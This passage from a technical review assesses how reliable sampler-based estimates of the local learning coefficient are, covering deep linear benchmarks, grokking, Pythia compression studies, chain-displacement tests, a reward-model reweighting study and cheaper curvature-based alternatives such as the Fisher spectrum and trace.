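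However, the ranking test is easier than comparing checkpoints. The true LLCs in the 10-million-parameter class can range from about 66,000 to 1.9 million by Aoyagi's formula, so most pairs are far apart. In the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the LLC estimate fell by only 1.57, or about 3%, in the third stage, after rises totalling 48.9. If two estimates have independent random errors of 10% each, they will get the direction of a 3% difference right only about 58% of the time, compared with about 98% if the errors are 1%.

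Neighbouring checkpoints are more alike than the benchmark's unrelated networks, so more of the sampler's errors may cancel when their estimates are compared. The benchmark can't show how much this helps, because it did not include successive training checkpoints of networks with known LLCs.

### Small nonlinear networks

Furman and Lau also compared the running times of SGLD and MALA, which corrects SGLD's numerical errors, on the roughly 800-parameter ReLU network mentioned earlier.

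SGLD was much faster than MALA on the larger datasets, and the measured difference in CPU time grew with dataset size. SGLD used 32 examples per step, while MALA used the whole dataset, which is about three times as many for 100 examples and 3,125 times as many for 100,000. Their estimates agreed closely, but this doesn't show that either one equals the true LLC, because both methods sampled a localized posterior and would share any error from the pull towards the checkpoint.

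Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated the LLC of one attention head over training, in a four-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. The head's true LLC is unknown, so the estimates could only be checked for consistency. They ran plain and preconditioned SGLD at four step sizes each. The preconditioned curves agreed well across step sizes, and the plain SGLD curves did not. When the step size was too large, the preconditioned sampler failed outright, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inconsistent values. Each curve took about 15 minutes on a TPU, so curves for all 32 heads at one step size would take about eight hours. Training the model took about an hour.

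A partial comparison with theory exists for modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a prime p. Networks trained on this task often show grokking: they fit the training examples early but start to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* derives LLC formulas for a two-layer network that squares the input to each of its K hidden neurons. For a typical solution after grokking, the formula is

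λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

Each neuron has 3p weights, but one direction in those weights doesn't add to the LLC, because scaling up the neuron's input weights and scaling down its output weights can leave the network's output unchanged. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the LLC is 80,896, slightly below the maximum of 81,408.

The experiments confirmed that the final estimate grows linearly with both p and K, but the main analysis did not compare the estimates with the values given by the formula. Linear growth is a weak test of accuracy because the number of parameters, 3pK, also grows linearly with both. An estimator that returned a fixed fraction of the parameter count would pass.

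The curves over training are more informative. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples improved, while training accuracy hardly changed. An estimate of total curvature followed almost the same path until the end of grokking. After that, the curvature estimate rose while the LLC estimate kept falling and then levelled off, so the LLC estimate contained some information that total curvature did not.

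But the study's formulas don't straightforwardly predict the fall. For a network that has only memorized the training examples, they give an LLC of at most 27,136 at these sizes, well below the 80,896 for the later solution. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first formula treats the input weights as fixed. According to the study, the LLC would also be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer neurons. For the LLC to fall below 27,136, the network would have to use fewer than about 344 of its 1,024 neurons.

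### How the tests differ from a real training run

Deep linear networks lack attention, nonlinear functions and some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent constraints that define the nearby set of solutions. In general, half that number is only an upper limit. For example, a loss of u⁴ has one constraint, u = 0, but its LLC is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Tests on deep linear networks therefore can't show how well a sampler handles quartic directions, which may occur in a transformer.

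The tests also used very different sampler settings from those that researchers use on large language models. Compared with the estimates for Pythia-6.9B, the largest tests had a far weaker pull relative to the loss and 500 times as many steps per chain. For the two-parameter network with loss (ab)², a perfect sampler at the Pythia settings would return about 0.0003 instead of the true value of 0.5. Accuracy in the tests is evidence that the method can work, but not that it is accurate with such a strong pull and such short chains.

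Most of the tests also start at a minimum, but the loss usually still has some slope at a checkpoint from the middle of training. Furman and Lau came closest to a checkpoint study by following deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs through training. When such a network starts from small weights, it learns one independent direction of the target at a time, so the loss falls in steps. Furman and Lau removed the slope at each checkpoint by replacing the training targets with the network's outputs at that checkpoint, which makes it an exact minimum. The LLC estimate rose each time the loss fell.

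But the true LLC was constant throughout. As long as every layer has full rank, adjusting the last layer can change any of the 25 entries of the product, so 25 directions are constrained and the LLC is 12.5. Randomly initialized layers have full rank, and training brings them close to a lower rank without reaching it. The estimate rose because the sampler took 100 steps of size 0.000001, in which the noise moves each parameter by only about 0.01. While the weights are small, moving them that little hardly changes the output, so most of the 25 directions add almost nothing to the estimate until the weights grow.

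## Do the estimates stay reliable at a billion parameters and beyond?

At a billion parameters and above, LLC estimates are informative about a model, but they probably don't measure its LLC. Urdshals and colleagues found that Pythia checkpoints with higher estimates are harder to compress. Ji and colleagues found that sampling with standard settings moves the weights of Pythia-1B by several times their typical size and drastically changes its predictions. The two teams used different samplers, settings and data, so the second result doesn't directly refute the first. But the first team's estimates imply such large increases in loss that their sampling chains must also have moved far from the checkpoint.

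### Compression as an independent check

Nobody can calculate the true LLC of a Pythia model, so Urdshals and colleagues compared their estimates with a related property they could measure separately, the model's tolerance of quantization. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. If many parameter settings near a checkpoint perform almost as well as the checkpoint itself, rounding its weights should do little harm.

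Their method takes a range from −m to m and an even number n_q. It moves any weight outside the range to the nearest edge, then rounds every weight to one of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values. With m at 0.07 and n_q at 16, there are 15 allowed values, 0.01 apart, so a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.07. Storing one weight takes about log₂ n_q bits, or 4 here. For each n_q, the team searched for the m that gave the lowest loss. The critical n_q is the smallest one that keeps the loss within 0.5 of its original value. They chose 0.5 because the loss starts to climb steeply around there. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

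The volume law suggests how the critical n_q should depend on the LLC. Picture the allowed values as a grid with spacing h. Rounding can move the checkpoint anywhere within one cell of the grid, and in d dimensions the cell's volume is proportional to h^d. Rounding is safe if the whole cell lies inside the region where the loss has risen by less than ε, which has a volume of about ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal gives h = ε^(λ/d). Since n_q grows in proportion to 1/h,

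log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

At a fixed tolerance, the number of bits per weight should therefore rise linearly with the LLC. The team acknowledges that the argument is informal, because a cell can have the same volume as the low-loss region without fitting inside it. For example, a square with sides of 0.1 has the same area as a strip of length 1 and width 0.01, but does not fit inside the strip.

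Over a large part of training, the measured critical n_q rises linearly with the LLC estimate in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, with an R² of at least 0.98. Urdshals and colleagues regard this as independent support for using LLC estimates at this scale. It is evidence that the estimates aren't mostly noise, since random estimates could not have put the checkpoints in the same order as the critical n_q.

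### Problems with the fits

The team left some checkpoints out of each fit before calculating R², and describes the fitted part of training only as a large range of steps. Leaving out points where a curve bends away from a line will raise R², so a value of 0.98 mostly measures how well a line fits the checkpoints that were kept.

The comparison also covers only steps 2,000 to 90,000. It omits the first 12 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, and it omits the last 53, which cover 37% of the training run, because of the apparent instability. Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a two-layer language model into stages, and that entire training run used fewer tokens than Pythia's first 2,500 steps. If large models go through similar stages after a similar amount of data, most of those stages would fall before the comparison begins.

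A more serious problem is that both quantities rise during training, and any two smoothly rising curves are likely to correlate. For example, the logarithm and the square root of the training step don't depend on the model, but a straight line relates them with an R² of 0.98 across evenly spaced steps from 10,000 to 90,000. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the critical n_q against the training step and got curves much like those against the LLC estimate. They expected this, because the estimate increases with the step, but it means the fits can't show whether the estimate predicts compressibility any better than the step number does.

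A fairer test would compare the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, or look at models whose estimates rise and fall. In the Pythia study, the estimates rose smoothly for all but the three smallest models, which have 14 million to 70 million parameters. The trend is therefore hardest to separate from a real relationship in the models with a billion parameters or more.

The slope doesn't match the theory either. With ε at 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. Even the highest possible LLC, d/2, would need only half a bit per weight. Doubling the critical n_q of Pythia-6.9B adds one bit per weight, so the LLC would have to rise by 6.9 billion, twice its maximum, but the estimates are only in the hundreds. The volume law describes very small tolerances and the formula drops constant factors, so nobody should expect the formula to give the right number of bits at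 a tolerance of 0.5. But without a matching slope, the only prediction left to test is that the relationship is linear, and other explanations predict nearly linear relationships too.

One such explanation involves only total curvature. Rounding to a spacing of Δ gives each weight a random error with variance of about Δ²/12. For a quadratic loss, this raises the loss by Δ²/24 times the total curvature, so the critical n_q grows roughly with the square root of the total curvature. When the pull towards the checkpoint dominates the sampling, the LLC estimate is proportional to the same total curvature, so the critical n_q would grow roughly with the square root of the estimate. If the estimate doubled over the fitted range, a straight line would still fit that curve with an R² of 0.998. The fits could therefore look just as good if both quantities were related to the LLC only through ordinary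 curvature.

Urdshals and colleagues tried other ways of damaging the models as well, and these gave a less tidy picture.

| Method | Relationship with the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Quantization, range chosen to minimize loss | Straight line over part of training, R² at least 0.98 |
| Quantization, range set by the largest weight | Rises, but a line fits less well |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly harder to compress as the estimate rises, but flat late in training for Pythia-6.9B |
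| Noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly less noise needed to do damage as the estimate rises |
| Noise of a fixed size | No simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

The most relevant exception is Pythia-6.9B, the largest model tested. Late in training, its LLC estimate kept rising while the model's resistance to factorization, the third method, levelled off. The team suggests that the tolerance may explain this, because this model's loss only starts to climb steeply after an increase of 1 to 1.5.

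### What an estimate in the hundreds implies

Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the problems of their method. Their LLC estimates were in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. By comparison, a deep linear network with ten layers of width 1,000 has 10 million parameters and an LLC of at least 275,000. Language models are a different kind of network, but it would be strange if the data constrained so few directions in the parameter space of a model that has memorized a lot of text.

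The estimates are too large in another sense. With nβ at 30, an estimate of 100 means that the draws had an average loss 3.3 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) above the checkpoint's. That increase cuts the geometric average of the probabilities given to the correct next tokens to about 1/28 of its former value. An estimate of 200 means an increase of 6.7 nats. A model that guesses uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. For a checkpoint with a loss of 2.5, draws no better than uniform guessing would give an estimate of about 250.

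The models sampled for these estimates had therefore lost most of their ability to predict text. The compression test allowed a loss increase of 0.5, which corresponds to an estimate of 15. The LLC describes how volume shrinks as the allowed increase goes to zero, and an average over such damaged models is weak evidence about that limit.

The team cites a proof by Chen and Murfet that the inverse temperature sets the resolution at which the sampler explores the loss landscape, but says that nobody fully understands this effect yet. It also regards the gap between estimated and true values as one of the work's main limitations.

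### How far chains move in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues measured directly what happens to the weights and predictions during sampling. To decide when a chain has gone too far, they defined a region in which the model's predictions stay essentially the same. A parameter setting is inside the region if it meets all of these limits:

- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the checkpoint's predictions is at most 0.02 nats.
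- The average loss changes by at most 0.1 nats.
- Accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points.
- No weight matrix or bias vector moves by more than half its typical size, measured as a root mean square.

The limits on predictions, loss and accuracy apply both at closing brackets and at all positions in the text. The setting must also meet every limit when the displacement is halved and quartered.

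The team then ran two chains for each of 24 cases, covering five single components and the full model at four checkpoints. They used plain SGLD with four combinations of the reference library's standard settings. They also tested the settings from their own large sweep and a version with a very strong pull.

| Settings | Distance moved ÷ typical weight | Chains ending inside the region | KL divergence | Bracket loss, full model |
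|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, η = 0.00001, nβ = 636 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| Standard, η = 0.0001, nβ = 636 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| Standard, η = 0.00001, nβ = 1,700 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Standard, η = 0.0001, nβ = 1,700 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.53 | 7.24 |
| Large sweep, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
| Strong pull, γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

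The distances and divergences are medians. The last column is for the final checkpoint, whose own bracket loss was 1.379. Under the standard settings, no chain ended inside the region, and the median KL divergence was at least 78 times the limit. A looser limit would hardly have changed this result.

In deep linear networks like those Hitchcock and Hoogland used, a chain can travel far along flat directions without changing the network's output, so large distances alone would not be a problem. The divergences are stronger evidence of one, because they show that these chains left the flat directions.

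### Why the noise takes over

The distance follows from simple arithmetic. Every SGLD step adds an independent random number with standard deviation √η to each weight. The variances add up, so after S steps the noise has spread each weight by about

√(η × S).

With a step size of 0.00001 and 160 steps, the noise alone would give a distance of 0.04, which the pull reduces to 0.038. With a step size of 0.0001, the noise alone would give 0.126, which the pull reduces to 0.089. The predicted distances differ by a factor of 2.33, and the measured ones, 2.96 and 6.88, differ by a factor of 2.32. This calculation includes the noise and the pull but not the loss. Changing nβ from 636 to 1,700 also made no difference to the distance, which confirms that the loss has almost no influence on how far the weights move. The distances also imply a typical weight of about 0.013 in these tests.

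A billion-parameter model has so many directions that the gradient is a tiny part of each step. In the large sweep, the noise in one step was about 100,000 times as long as the gradient term. Under the standard settings, the gradient term was larger but still less than half a percent as long as the noise.

Even so, the gradient affected the loss. Random noise spreads over all directions and partly cancels out over successive steps, while the gradient keeps pushing along the directions that matter most for the loss. In the large sweep, the full model's draws at the final checkpoint had an average bracket loss of 10.56. When Ji and colleagues removed the gradient and kept the noise identical, the average was 11.59, which is worse than uniform guessing. The full sampler therefore raised the loss by about nine-tenths as much as noise alone.

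Under the standard settings, the gradient was strong enough to train the model on the bracket strings, which produced negative estimates in 21 to 24 of the 24 cases. At the smaller step size, the median estimates were −172 with nβ at 636 and −544 with nβ at 1,700, which correspond to a drop of about 0.3 nats in average loss. For the full model at the end of training, sampling lowered the bracket loss from 1.379 to 0.81, even though it moved the weights by several times their typical size. The sampler had turned the checkpoint into a different model that was better at these strings, so an estimate based on its draws doesn't describe the checkpoint.

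### Holding the chains in place

Ji and colleagues tested a stronger pull toward the checkpoint. An otherwise free weight spreads by 1/√γ, so they calculate that holding it to 5% of its typical size takes a γ of about 700,000. At a γ of 1,000,000, every chain stayed inside the region, but the loss had almost no effect on the draws, which were just the checkpoint plus Gaussian noise. Such draws can still be used to measure total curvature, but producing them doesn't require a Langevin sampler, and they can't be used to count constrained directions as the LLC does. The team concludes that tuning the chain can't solve the problem and that researchers must impose the region on the draws directly.

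The figure of 700,000 isn't a sharp threshold, and a weaker pull might be enough for some components. A γ of only about 44,000 would give a spread of 20% of the typical weight. When the team added noise with that spread to single components, every draw stayed inside the region for about half of the component and checkpoint combinations. A full model, however, has many more weights to disturb at once.

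It may also be possible to raise the inverse temperature together with the pull, since only their ratio matters for a quadratic loss. At the ratio used for the Pythia estimates, a γ of 700,000 would go with an nβ of 70,000, about the same as in the largest deep linear network tests. But the loss increase would then be much smaller, so measuring it would take far more data, and processing that data takes a lot of compute for a language model with billions of parameters. High inverse temperatures also caused many of the convergence failures in the more careful sampler that Ji and colleagues used on single components.

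### What the far-moving chains still tracked

Chains that leave the checkpoint's neighbourhood can still produce useful estimates. In the large sweep by Ji and colleagues, the component estimates tracked how well the model's activations encode the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a median partial correlation of 0.46. The model learns this feature during training, and the share of its variation that a linear probe could explain on held-out data rose from 3% to 68%. None of the team's measurements inside the neighbourhood tracked the encoding as closely.

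However, when the team compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints instead of the levels, the partial correlation was only 0.02. This may be partly because the changes are small and each estimate is noisy. Still, researchers estimate the LLC at many checkpoints to find out when something changes, and on this test the estimates gave almost no information about timing.

The estimates for the full model had a simpler explanation. Across all 154 checkpoints, they correlated with the negative of the model's own loss at 0.99, both for strings with two types of bracket and for strings with four. If the draws are so badly damaged that their loss is about the same at every checkpoint, then

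estimate ≈ nβ × (constant − loss at the checkpoint).

The estimate rises simply because the checkpoint's loss falls, so the LLC curve is the loss curve inverted. A formula that makes the estimate proportional to a constant minus the checkpoint's loss, with the same constant for all checkpoints, accounts for 86% of the variation with two types of bracket and 92% with four. The best-fitting constants are losses of 9.0 and 9.8 nats per closing bracket, respectively, slightly lower than the loss from uniform guessing.

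Most of this agreement comes from the start of training, when the loss falls fastest. From step 2,000 onwards, a constant accounts for only 18% of the variation in the estimates for two types of bracket and 49% for four. So the later estimates reflect something besides the loss, though it isn't clear what.

The same effect could explain part of the smooth rise in the Pythia estimates of Urdshals and colleagues. With their nβ of 30, each fall of 1 nat in the checkpoint's loss adds 30 to the estimate if the average loss of the sampler's draws stays constant. They could test this without new sampling by dividing each estimate by 30 and adding the checkpoint's loss, which gives the average loss of the draws. The LLC curve contains information beyond the loss curve only to the extent that this average changes across checkpoints.

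### Comparing the two set-ups

The two studies in the table differ in almost every setting. The table also includes a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores chatbot answers. The last column gives the spread that noise and pull alone would produce by the end of a plain SGLD chain.

| Study | Sampler | Data | nβ | γ | Steps per chain | Spread per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia-1B | Preconditioned | Web text and other documents | 30 | 300 | 100 | 0.045 |
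| Ji and colleagues, standard settings | Plain | Bracket strings | 636 or 1,700 | 100 | 160 | 0.038 or 0.089 |
| Ji and colleagues, large sweep, one head | Plain | Bracket strings | 1.77 | 0.012 | 160 | 0.063 |
| *Patterning in Practice*, Gemma 2 9B | Preconditioned | Pairs of chatbot answers | 300 | 50,000 | 3,000 | 0.0045 |

Some of these differences favour the Pythia study. The preconditioned sampler gave accurate estimates over a much wider range of step sizes in large deep linear networks. The Pythia study also sampled on the kind of text the models trained on, with 32 long sequences per batch, which gives the sampler less opportunity to specialize than 128 short bracket strings do. Its reported estimates were positive and mostly rose smoothly.

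Bracket strings are also an unusual test because the task is narrow and Pythia-1B gets only 60% of the closing brackets right, which left plenty of room for the loss to fall. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model and one synthetic task. Some of their results changed on natural text containing brackets. With the careful sampler, the correlation between a component's estimate and the effect of disabling it was 0.64 on bracket strings but 0.16 on natural text, though the natural text had only 177 closing brackets to score.

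But the Pythia settings don't seem to keep the weights much closer to the checkpoint. On its own, a γ of 300 allows a spread of 0.058 per weight, and plain SGLD would reach 0.045 in 100 steps on Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues' measurements imply a typical weight of 0.013 to 0.024, depending on the component and checkpoint, so a spread of 0.045 would be about two to three and a half times the typical weight. That is similar to the distance under the standard settings with the smaller step size. Preconditioning allows longer steps, which would probably bring the spread closer to 0.058. For Pythia-6.9B, the smaller step size would limit the spread to about 0.017 in plain SGLD, though preconditioning could raise that too.

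The test with the strong pull gives a rough idea of how much noise the full model can tolerate. At the final checkpoint, a spread of about 0.001 per weight raised the bracket loss by 0.029. If the loss stays roughly quadratic a little further out, a spread of 0.0042 would raise it by 0.5, the tolerance in the compression test. The Pythia settings produce a spread about ten times that. This calculation covers one task at one checkpoint, but it is consistent with the loss increases of several nats that the Pythia estimates imply.

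Urdshals and colleagues could make the same comparison for ordinary text, because they measured how much fixed-size noise it takes to raise each model's loss by 0.5. If that amount is well below the spread of their chains, their draws were outside the tolerance even without any effect from the gradient.

Neither study tested the other's set-up. Ji and colleagues didn't measure displacement with preconditioned SGLD, at γ = 300, or on ordinary text, and they studied only one model size. Urdshals and colleagues didn't report how far their chains moved or how much the predictions changed. They also didn't run a control with the gradient removed or compare the estimates with compressibility after accounting for the training step and the loss.

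Filling most of these gaps would take little compute. At about 30 minutes per estimate, sampling 20 checkpoints of Pythia-1B with the compression study's settings would take about 10 GPU-hours. Recording the distances and predictions during sampling would add little to that. The noise-only control needs no gradients, so it would take about a third as long. If the control's curve had the same shape as the full sampler's, the Langevin dynamics would be adding nothing beyond simple noise at these settings.

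### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence, since it used the draws to change a model and then checked whether the change worked. The draws came from sampling around a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Such models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, even when the content is worse.

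The team used the draws to calculate susceptibilities rather than to estimate the LLC. A susceptibility predicts how giving more weight to one training pair would change the model's loss on a benchmark. From the susceptibilities for 74,508 training pairs, the team worked out new weights that should reduce the bias, then retrained the reward model. The paper first gives the plain SGLD formula, but the experiments used the preconditioned version.

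On the hardest part of the benchmark, where the worse answer is longer or more formatted, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five training runs, while overall accuracy hardly changed. On the easy part, where the better answer is longer or more formatted, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, as expected from a model that relies less on style. A simpler reweighting by answer length alone did much worse. The original weights also worked on related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, raising accuracy on the hard part by 16.0 and 13.6 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points.

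The susceptibilities also helped explain a failure. After retraining, the model did much worse on harmless questions that sound dangerous, which it should answer. The team suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, because the method had given these pairs unusually low weights. Restoring their normal weights reduced the fall in accuracy on the easy questions of this type from 44.1 to 13.3 points. If the draws had contained only noise about the model, the method probably would not have singled out a group of examples that mattered this much.

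This success depended on a much stronger pull than the Pythia study used. A γ of 50,000 limits the spread to about 0.0045 per weight, about a thirteenth of what a γ of 300 allows. The chains were also long enough to reach that limit. Each ran for about 3,000 steps (100 draws, 30 steps apart), and even in plain SGLD, a weight with no effect on the loss would need only about 600 steps to reach 95% of its final variance.

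However, a pull this strong also reduces the influence of the loss on the draws. The ratio of nβ to γ is 0.006, compared with 0.1 for the Pythia estimates, so a direction needs a curvature of at least 167 for the loss to constrain it more than the pull does. If the pull controls most directions and the losses are roughly linear over such short distances, then the covariance of two losses is the inner product of their gradients divided by γ, and the susceptibilities mostly measure whether two sets of examples push the model's weights in the same direction. That is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't depend on the exponent in the volume law. Comparing the results with weights calculated directly from gradients would show whether the sampling had added anything.

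*Patterning in Practice* says that the relationship between its SGLD samples and the localized posterior is not under good theoretical control, partly because the step size is fixed. The paper also changed the training weights far more than the linear theory allows. It treats the susceptibilities as a guide to the direction of the change, and the success of such a large change as an experimental finding. It used the same benchmark to define the target and to measure the improvement. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a separate benchmark, which the team had consulted when choosing its settings.

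The work took about 2,000 GPU-hours on B200s, a newer chip than the H200. Most of that time probably went to measuring the loss on 74,508 training pairs at each of 400 draws, which takes about 30 million evaluations, while the sampling steps processed only 192,000 pairs. The team didn't run the sampler on the 27-billion-parameter model and instead reused the weights from the 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model's improvement is therefore evidence that the weights transfer, but not that the sampler works at that size.

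## Could another measurement do the same job for less?

Several other measurements can replace LLC sampling for some purposes, and a few take much less compute. None gives the exponent in the volume law. Most measure curvature, which is a poor substitute if directions without curvature matter at the distances a sampler explores. In Pythia-1B, however, Ji and colleagues found almost nothing beyond curvature as long as the model's predictions stayed the same.

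The table compares the compute needed for one typical component of Pythia-1B. Every row except the second uses the team's 128 bracket strings, or 16,384 tokens per pass.

| Measurement | Passes | Tokens | Compute, short SGLD run = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short SGLD run, 2 chains of 160 steps | 320 gradients | 0.33 million | 1 |
| SGLD with the Pythia compression study's settings | 400 gradients | 26 million | 80 |
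| Fisher spectrum | 128 matrix-vector products | 2.1 million | 13 |
| Fisher trace | 64 matrix-vector products | 1.0 million | 6 |
| Metropolis-corrected sampling | 3,072 forward passes | 50 million | 100 |
| Basin volume, 100 directions | 1,500 forward passes | 25 million | 50 |
| Switching the component off | 1 forward pass | 0.016 million | 0.03 |

The last column assumes 2 operations per parameter per token for a forward pass, 3 for a gradient of a component halfway up the model, and 6 for a matrix-vector product. It does not account for the computation avoided by storing the outputs of earlier layers. The basin-volume row assumes 15 loss evaluations per direction.

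### The Fisher spectrum

For a quadratic loss, the LLC estimate is ½ Σ nβμ/(nβμ + γ), so anyone who knows the curvatures μ can calculate it without sampling. With the KL divergence as the loss, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix. An attention head in Pythia-1B has 2.1 million parameters, so its matrix has 4.4 trillion entries. Finding all the eigenvalues directly takes compute proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) calls this infeasible for large models and uses randomized methods whose compute grows linearly with that number.

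Ji and colleagues used one of these methods, stochastic Lanczos quadrature. It never stores the matrix and only needs the product of the matrix with a given vector, which a program can get by differentiating the gradient along that vector. Each product takes about twice as much compute as a gradient.

1. Draw a random vector, called a probe, and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply it by the Fisher matrix. Record how much of the result lies along the vector, remove that part, and record the length of what remains. Scale the remainder to length 1 to get the next vector.
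3. Continue until there have been 32 products, removing any overlap with all the earlier vectors each time.
4. Arrange the recorded numbers in a 32 × 32 matrix, with the overlaps on the diagonal and the lengths beside it. Its 32 eigenvalues serve as sample curvatures. The squared first entry of each eigenvector is that curvature's weight, and the weights add up to 1.
5. Put each sample curvature into ½ nβμ/(nβμ + γ), take the weighted sum and multiply it by the number of parameters.
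6. Repeat with three more probes and average the results.

The earlier loss has curvatures of 100, 1 and 0, and its exact estimate is 0.500 with nβ at 30 and γ at 300. If the probe points equally along all three directions, one product gives a single sample curvature, the average of 33.7, and an estimate of 1.16. Two products give sample curvatures of 99.995, with a weight of one third, and 0.495, with a weight of two thirds. The first represents the steep direction and the second represents the other two together, so the estimate is 0.502. A third product gives the exact answer. For a real component, 32 sample curvatures have to represent millions of actual ones.

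Four probes of 32 products each process 2.1 million tokens, 6.4 times as many as a short SGLD run, and take about 13 times the compute. But one spectrum gives the quadratic estimate at every nβ and γ, so computing it takes about as much compute as running short chains at 13 settings. It also requires no step-size tuning or burn-in. Covering all 144 components at 154 checkpoints took 2.8 million products and 46.5 billion tokens, about 15% of the number used to train Pythia. These runs used 64-bit arithmetic, which is slow on most GPUs, so they probably took longer than you'd expect from the token count.

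The four probes agreed closely. At the final checkpoint, with a ratio of nβ to γ of one million, their estimates varied by 1.4% for the median component. (All ratios and distances in this section measure each weight in units of its typical size.) This spread doesn't include any error from stopping after 32 products, because all four probes share that error. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) used 1,200 products per probe to resolve the spectra of its networks. It found that one probe was enough and that the number of products was always the main limit on accuracy. The error from using too few products should be larger at high ratios, where the estimate depends on very small curvatures.

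Ji and colleagues partially checked this by drawing parameter settings directly from the Gaussian distribution that a quadratic loss implies, for 33 components at 28 checkpoints. At a ratio of 10,000, these draws agreed with the spectrum to within 10% in 99% of cases. They didn't run the check at a ratio of one million.

Estimating the LLC from the spectrum assumes a quadratic loss. To measure the resulting error, the team compared the actual loss at each of the same draws with its quadratic approximation. Most of the difference comes from quartic terms, which grow with the fourth power of distance. Correcting for this difference changed the LLC estimate by a median of less than 0.1% at every setting, and by 0.032% at a ratio of 10,000.

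Even an exact spectrum would not give a single LLC, because the estimate in Pythia-1B has no plateau. A researcher can plot the estimate at a fixed ratio across checkpoints. The choice of ratio is arbitrary, but the spectrum makes it easy to check whether a rise or fall also appears at other ratios.

### The Fisher trace

At low ratios, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, which is the trace of the Fisher matrix. Ji and colleagues estimated the trace from 64 random directions, using one matrix-vector product for each. Adding noise to the weights and measuring the average KL divergence also gives an estimate of the trace, and requires only forward passes. When the noise moves each weight by about 2.5% of its typical size, the average KL divergence matches the value predicted from the trace with a median error within 0.04%.

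The team compared each component's trace with its causal effect, which they measured by setting the component's output to zero and calculating the KL divergence from the original predictions. After controlling for loss, weight size and training step, they found a median partial correlation of 0.51 between changes in the trace and changes in the causal effect from one checkpoint to the next. The correlation was positive for 97% of components. The team also retested 33 components on a fresh set of bracket strings and got almost the same trace curves, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

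Most of that relationship is a trend shared by the whole model. When the team paired each component's trace with the median causal effect of all the components, the correlation was still 0.50. When they paired it with the causal effect of a randomly chosen other component, the correlation was 0.26. So the trace can show when components in general started to matter more, but it is weak evidence about which ones did.

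A component's trace can also change when its own weights don't. To find the source of each change, the team built hybrid models from the weights of two checkpoints. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, those in later parts of the model for 44%, and those in earlier parts for 35%. The late rise in the trace came almost entirely from changes in the components' inputs. A component-restricted LLC estimate can also change when the component's weights don't, because it depends on the same curvatures.

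The trace of a group of components is also exactly the sum of their separate traces, so it can't show whether the components constrain each other. For the eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer, changes in the summed trace correlated at 0.71 with the sum of the heads' separate causal effects, but at 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together.

The large-ratio estimate from the spectrum is more specific to each component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own causal effect and at 0.13 with the model-wide median. But for the 26 components that carry out the bracket task, the correlation with causal effect was only 0.09. The team attributes this to these components growing stronger along directions that the data already constrained, which raises the total curvature without adding to the count.

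Another curvature measure did much better than either. It measures how sharply the predictions respond to scaling a component's output slightly up or down, and its changes correlated at 0.97 with changes in causal effect. This isn't very surprising, since removing a component means scaling its output all the way to zero. The curvature measure takes four forward passes, compared with one for removing the component. If the aim is to learn when a component starts to matter for a known task, removing it at every checkpoint is the most direct method and takes the least compute.

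### Sampling with a correction step

Ji and colleagues also sampled each component of the final checkpoint with a Metropolis method that, like MALA, accepts or rejects every proposed move. If u is the current displacement from the checkpoint, the sampler proposes

u′ = √(1 − a²) u + a r ξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise, r is the spread that the pull towards the checkpoint allows, and a sets the size of the move. It accepts the proposal with probability

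min(1, exp(−nβ [K(u′) − K(u)])),

where K is the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions. If it rejects the proposal, the chain stays where it is and counts the same setting again. Unlike MALA, the sampler needs no gradients.

Each estimate used four chains of 768 moves, with the first 256 moves of each chain as burn-in. Computing the loss on all 128 strings at every move took about 50 million tokens of forward passes for one component. The 288 runs covered 144 components, each on bracket strings and on natural text, and all passed the team's convergence checks.

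The chains converged easily because the loss hardly constrained them. With r at 0.1 and nβ at 1,000, the ratio was 10, low enough that the estimate was nearly proportional to the trace. On the bracket strings, the estimate and the trace ranked the components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997. Computing the trace took 32 matrix-vector products, about a thirtieth of the compute used for the chains. Counting directions requires much higher inverse temperatures, at which the team's gradient-based sampler often failed to converge.

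Sampling the eight first-layer heads together gave an estimate of 3.90, which is lower than the 4.14 total of their separate estimates. The trace can't reveal this shortfall, which the quadratic formula predicts when components constrain some of the same directions.

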